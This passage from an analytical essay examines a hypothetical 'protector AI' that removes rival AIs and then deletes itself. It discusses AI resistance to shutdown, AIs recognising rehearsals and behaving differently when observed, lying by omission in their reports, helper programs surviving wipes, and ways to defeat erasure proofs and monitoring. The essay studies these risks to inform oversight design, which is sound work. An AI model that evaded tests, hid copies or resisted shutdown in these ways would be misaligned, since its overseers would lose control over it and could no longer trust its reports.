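Thorstad objects that neutrality makes an AI less useful, because extra time is often valuable. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run and a hundred in a long one, a perfectly neutral agent would still choose the short run half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how well an agent uses the time it has chosen. Thorstad compares this to deciding not to pay taxes because you would be better off keeping the money whether or not you go to jail. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

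A neutral protector AI would be vulnerable to its rivals, because a neutral AI won't give anything up to avoid being shut down, whoever is doing it. It might attack a rival because that was its job, but it wouldn't give anything up merely to keep the rival from shutting it down first. Designers would have to protect it in some other way, or train it to resist shutdown by everyone except its operators, which would bring back the problem of recognising a genuine order.

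Neutrality also wouldn't give the AI a reason to end itself, so somebody would have to shut it down. This may be an advantage, because people could decide when the work was finished, but the plan would fail if the operators died, disagreed or decided to keep the AI for themselves.

Helper programs are a problem here too. In the discussion under the LessWrong version, a defender of the proposal concedes that neutrality alone doesn't stop an AI from creating them, because it would create any helper that was useful however long the AI ran. The defender adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral AI wouldn't give up anything to hide its helpers from people. People would therefore be more likely to find all the helpers, but a protector that worked through thousands of networks might create too many to track down, even if it hid none of them.

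### The limits of testing

The AI would remove its rivals and end itself only once, and it could not practise this at full scale. Developers could run smaller rehearsals in which the AI removes a few dozen weaker AIs from a closed network and then deletes itself. If it deleted itself in all 300 of 300 rehearsals, they could be fairly confident that its failure rate was below 1 percent, at least in rehearsals, because an AI with a 1 percent chance of failing each one would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all.

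*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a reason why the real event might turn out differently. It assumes that training determines how an AI behaves in situations it has met, but leaves open what it values in situations it hasn't. For every goal that favours shutting down in a new situation, there may then be many others that fit the training just as well and favour carrying on. If there are nine such goals for each one that favours shutdown, and all are equally likely, a sufficiently patient AI has a 90 percent chance of avoiding shutdown.

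Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the ways an AI might extend its training to new situations are equally likely. AIs learn general concepts, and one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He is probably right about most new situations, but after a real removal, nobody is left who could punish the AI for refusing to shut down. An AI that has learned to honour shutdown requests only when refusal gets it into trouble would then refuse, even though it would have passed all the same rehearsals as an AI that has learned to honour them regardless.

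Training a protector AI might teach it to resist shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) considers why some models resisted shutdown in experiments such as Schlatter and colleagues' test with maths problems. One suggested cause is that developers reward models for reaching the right answer, which may also teach them to work around obstacles. Chin argues that a useful agent has to persist despite setbacks but mustn't treat a human order to stop as one of them. A protector AI would need unusual persistence, because its rivals and their owners would be trying to stop it.

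The AI might also recognise when it is in a rehearsal. Chin reports that current models tend to behave differently when they believe someone is observing them. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of being trustworthy, and that half of all untrustworthy AIs recognise every rehearsal and pass it, while the other half eventually fail. If the AI passes every rehearsal, the probability that it is trustworthy rises to 89 percent. Further rehearsals would not raise it any more, because the remaining untrustworthy AIs would recognise and pass those too.

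Researchers are trying to make tests harder to recognise. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns recordings of AI agents at work into shutdown tests and examines how easily they can be recognised as tests. This is a sensible way to test ordinary agents, but there are no recordings of an AI removing all its rivals from which to build a similar test.

If rehearsals were indistinguishable from the real event, they could work even on an untrustworthy AI. Suppose that refusing to end itself is worth 100 to the AI if the removal was real, and costs it 10 in a rehearsal, because its developers would then retrain it. If it ends itself, it gets 0 either way. With *t* as the probability that it is in a rehearsal, refusing is worth

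100 × (1 − *t*) − 10 × *t* = 100 − 110*t*,

so the AI ends itself whenever *t* is above about 91 percent. Developers who ran 99 convincing rehearsals for every real operation would get an AI that ended itself out of caution, whatever its goals. But to do the real job, a protector AI needs access to networks all over the world, and it could use any of them to check whether its rivals were really gone.

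## Proving that an AI has been deleted

A protector AI could use its access to the world's networks to check whether its rivals were gone. People would need a check of their own, both for the rivals and for the protector. Anyone who says that an AI no longer exists is making three separate claims:

- this device no longer holds the model;
- no other device holds it;
- nobody can soon recreate it.

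Cryptographers can prove that a single device no longer holds the model, at least if the device is small. Inspectors can collect evidence that no other device holds the model, but they can't prove it. A one-time check can't show whether anybody can soon recreate the model, because that depends on what people do later.

### Filling a memory with random data

If an AI may be controlling a computer, the computer's message that a file is gone means little. A *proof of secure erasure* replaces the message with a test. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed the first one in 2010, for cheap devices such as wireless sensors. It works as follows:

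1. The verifier, a computer that the inspectors trust, generates enough random bits to fill the device's whole memory and sends them.
2. The device writes them over everything it holds.
3. The device sends the same bits back.
4. The verifier checks that they match.

If a device is sent enough random data to fill its memory and can return every bit, it must have stored all of that data, which leaves no room for old data. The device can't compress random data to make room.

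Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a short code calculated from all the data instead. Calculating the code requires a key, which is the last part of the data the verifier sends, so the device must keep everything until then. With an ordinary checksum, the device could calculate the code as the data arrived and throw the data away. Sending the random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds.

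The proof works only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has altered the hardware, since an extra memory chip could hold the old data. The device must also have no outside help, because another machine could store the random data and work out the answer while the device kept the model. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the device's radio to prevent this.

### Timed replies

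Cutting off all communication is difficult. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues proved in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) that it isn't necessary if any helper is far enough away. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks one at a time, and each reply has to arrive before the device could have fetched the block from a helper.

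A device that keeps old data in a fraction *f* of its memory can't answer questions about that part. Its chance of passing *r* random questions is roughly

(1 − *f*)ʳ.

With 71 questions, a device that has kept 10 percent of its old data has about a 0.06 percent chance of passing, but one that has kept only 1 percent passes about half the time.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) is the first direct comparison of such methods, and covers tests of seven on three small devices. The fastest took 1.3 seconds to process 8 kilobytes but guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. The fastest method that times the device's replies took 7.2 seconds and, with 71 questions, guarantees the erasure of 90 percent. None of the tests erased more than 8 kilobytes.

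An AI model is vastly larger. With one trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) at one byte each, it fills one terabyte. Overwriting that much over a 10-gigabit link takes

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the device has exactly one terabyte of memory, it can't pass the test and keep a useful part of the model. But if it has 100 terabytes, the whole model takes up only 1 percent of the memory, and 71 questions would miss it about half the time. The verifier would have to ask about 690 questions to have a 99.9 percent chance of catching it.

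### From one device to a data centre

Asking more questions adds little time in a data centre, because each reply takes a millisecond or less. Filling the memory takes much longer. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey describes experiments with Nvidia's AI hardware and puts the memory of one large rack at 500 terabytes. Sending that much random data would take two to three hours even at 400 gigabits per second.

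Alternatively, the hardware could calculate the data itself from a short random seed, using a method from Bursuc and colleagues. The post estimates that this would take 43 minutes for one tray of a GB200 system, not counting its disks. With the disks, wiping a system could take more than 24 hours. A test drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 when the experimenters filled it completely.

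This method also needs an assumption about the processor's speed, because a cheat could throw away the data and recalculate a block when the verifier asked for it. The processor in the test could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in the one millisecond allowed for a reply. Recalculating a missing block takes at least 65,536 steps, so the cheat would be too slow. But an undeclared processor twice as fast could do about 81,800 steps and pass. The verifier could demand a longer calculation, though that would slow the wipe.

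The operators also have to wipe everything at once. If they wiped one disk at a time, the model could move from a disk they hadn't wiped yet to one they had. Even network switches have memory that needs wiping. Some memory has to hold the wiping program, though samdorey expects this to be less than a gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes). A gibibyte is far too small to hold a one-terabyte model, but it could hold about 100,000 programs the size of Welchia, so an AI's helper programs could survive a wipe that destroyed the AI.

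It is hard to know how much memory a flash drive has, because it can keep old data in blocks that it no longer lists. *Schemes for Privacy Data Destruction in a NAND Flash Memory* (2020) warns that a check has to include these blocks. The most reliable check is to read every physical block, but *Security of IoT Device* (2022) calls this far too slow and expensive to recommend. Owners who no longer need the drives could shred them instead, if they know where all of them are.

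Inspectors could also watch for copies leaving the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices on every data cable that would record a fingerprint of whatever passed through, so that auditors could later demand the original data and check it. An AI might still send data out secretly, for example through radio signals from its hardware. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, thinks that holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but a program the size of Welchia would take only 80 seconds. The monitoring also has to start before anyone makes a copy, because it can't show what left the building earlier.

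### The missing copies

Imagine that 500 copies of a model exist and that a search finds each with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. The probability of finding them all is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

or less than 1 percent, and on average the search misses five. For a 90 percent chance of finding every copy, it could miss only about one copy in 4,750.

The chances of finding each copy probably aren't independent. If the copies are stored in ten places, and the search finds either everything in a place or nothing, the chance of complete success rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. A failure would then leave at least 50 copies instead of about five. Keeping the weights in a few monitored places would therefore help a great deal, but the developers would have to start long before anyone wanted to delete the model.

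Searchers who don't know how many copies of an AI exist could estimate the number by searching twice, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two independent searches each find 400 copies, and 320 of the copies appear in both, the estimated total is 400 × 400 / 320 = 500. Together the searches have found 480 different copies, so about 20 are missing. This works if all copies are equally easy to find. A backup in a locked drawer is hard to find both times, so the estimate would probably be too low.

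Some copies belong to people who do not intend to declare them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, warns that stolen weights and algorithms would let more groups compete at the frontier of AI. The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, points out that an attacker who can read a GPU's memory can extract a model's weights, even if the computer's main processor is protected. A one-terabyte copy of the weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

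A search for copies would also miss a smaller model that somebody had trained to imitate the original's answers. Its weights would be different, so nothing in its file need match the original, but it might have kept some of the dangerous abilities. Deleting the original wouldn't affect this smaller model, published research, or what the developers remember. With that knowledge and enough chips, somebody could train a replacement within months.

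### What inspectors could detect

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe how states could check whether others are keeping an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking the computing a state declares and making sure it has no undeclared computing. The paper proposes six largely independent kinds of evidence, from security features in the chips to whistleblowers and spies. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

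This limit matters because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A one-terabyte model fits into the memory of 16 H100s, which draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. The 200,000 H100s in the 72-day training run described earlier would draw about 140 megawatts. Monitoring the power supply could therefore reveal someone rebuilding the AI, but it would be unlikely to detect a surviving copy that was running and could not detect a stored copy, which draws no power.

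*Chip inventories* have a similar weakness. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would support them with location tracking and monitoring of smugglers, repair shops and the black market. If the world had 10 million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 would still be missing. Those chips would take about four years to repeat the 72-day training run, but they could run 625 copies of the finished model at once.

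*Inspections* work best at known sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends cameras inside data centres and joint monitoring of the entrances, mainly to stop anyone from secretly moving chips. Data centres could also be specially equipped to keep verifiable records of their work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that such records could show that a particular centre had done no significant forbidden work, but couldn't cover centres without the equipment.

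States may also refuse to let inspectors in. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence-gathering instead. Satellites might spot a large data centre, but they could not detect an AI's files.

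*Whistleblowers* are the only source on this list that could plausibly reveal a stored copy. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, a project known to 200 people has a 98 percent chance of exposure, while a hidden backup known to five has only about a 10 percent chance.

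| Method | A copy in storage | A copy running on 16 hidden chips | A new model in training on thousands of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | No use | Works only if the count is almost perfect | Likely to reveal missing chips |
| Inspection of known sites | Works only if the copy is there | Works only if the chips are there | Good at known sites, no use elsewhere |
| Power monitoring | No use | Very unlikely to help | Likely to reveal a large site |
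| Whistleblowers | Weak, since few people know | Weak, since few people know | Strong, since many people know |

These methods are much better at detecting a rebuilt system than a hidden one. They could support the claim that nobody can soon recreate the AI, as long as inspectors kept using them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that states could verify the use of AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think verification is achievable, but expect states to find ways around the technical methods until researchers have solved a list of open problems.

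Cankaya argues that perfect monitoring isn't necessary because a state that cheats has to avoid detection every time. If a hidden project has a 1 percent chance of discovery each day, its chance of staying hidden for a year is under 3 percent. The argument is strong when applied to projects that have to keep working, but it doesn't help much with a backup in a drawer, which does nothing that inspectors could detect.

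### Destroying in front of witnesses

In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present. It kept poor records and couldn't later prove what had happened to the weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because its government wrongly believed that Iraq still had such weapons. To prove that weapons have been destroyed, somebody has to count them first and watch their destruction, because a destroyed weapon and a well-hidden one look the same in the records afterwards.

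If a protector AI deleted its rivals in a sudden secret operation, a government that had owned one couldn't prove that it had no backup, just as Iraq couldn't prove that it had no banned weapons. Other governments might attack it over a copy that didn't exist. With joint retirement, both sides could at least count the copies beforehand and watch each other delete them.

Witnesses would still face ambiguous results. Cankaya points out that a check may fail because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray changing one bit. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every failed check as cheating, but excusing them all could let cheats go undetected. He wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of closer investigations that would lead to a clear answer.

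### When only the AI can check

All these methods assume that people or their computers can do the checking. But the plan needs a protector AI because people can't find and disable every rival themselves. That means they probably can't confirm that every rival is gone either, and would have to rely on the protector's report.

People could demand better evidence for devices they know about. The AI could give them a list of every machine where it had found a rival, and they could run an erasure test on each. The verifier can be a simple computer, such as the laptop used in Gil-Pons and colleagues' experiments. It would have to be out of the AI's reach, since an AI that controlled it could make any test succeed. But the tests wouldn't cover any machine that the AI had left off the list.

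People could test the list by hiding harmless decoy models around the world and seeing whether the AI reported them. If it found all 100 decoys, they could be about 95 percent confident that it finds at least 97 percent of similar copies. At 97 percent, it would miss 15 copies out of 500. To support the standard calculated earlier, at most one miss in 4,750, it would have to find more than 14,000 decoys without missing any. Rival AIs might also hide their copies better than people hide decoys, and an untrustworthy protector could report every decoy while leaving out one real ally.

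A second AI could check the first, but somebody would then have to check and remove the second. If rival states each supplied a checker, the two would be less likely to share a fault or deceive people in the same way. The states would still have two powerful AIs to shut down, each with helper programs that perhaps only that AI could list.

A copy on a disconnected machine may also come back after the search, for example if somebody plugs in a forgotten backup a year later, so people might have to keep the protector running as a guardian. If they let it delete itself after the first search, they would lose the only system able to repeat the search and would have only an old report that no copies remained.
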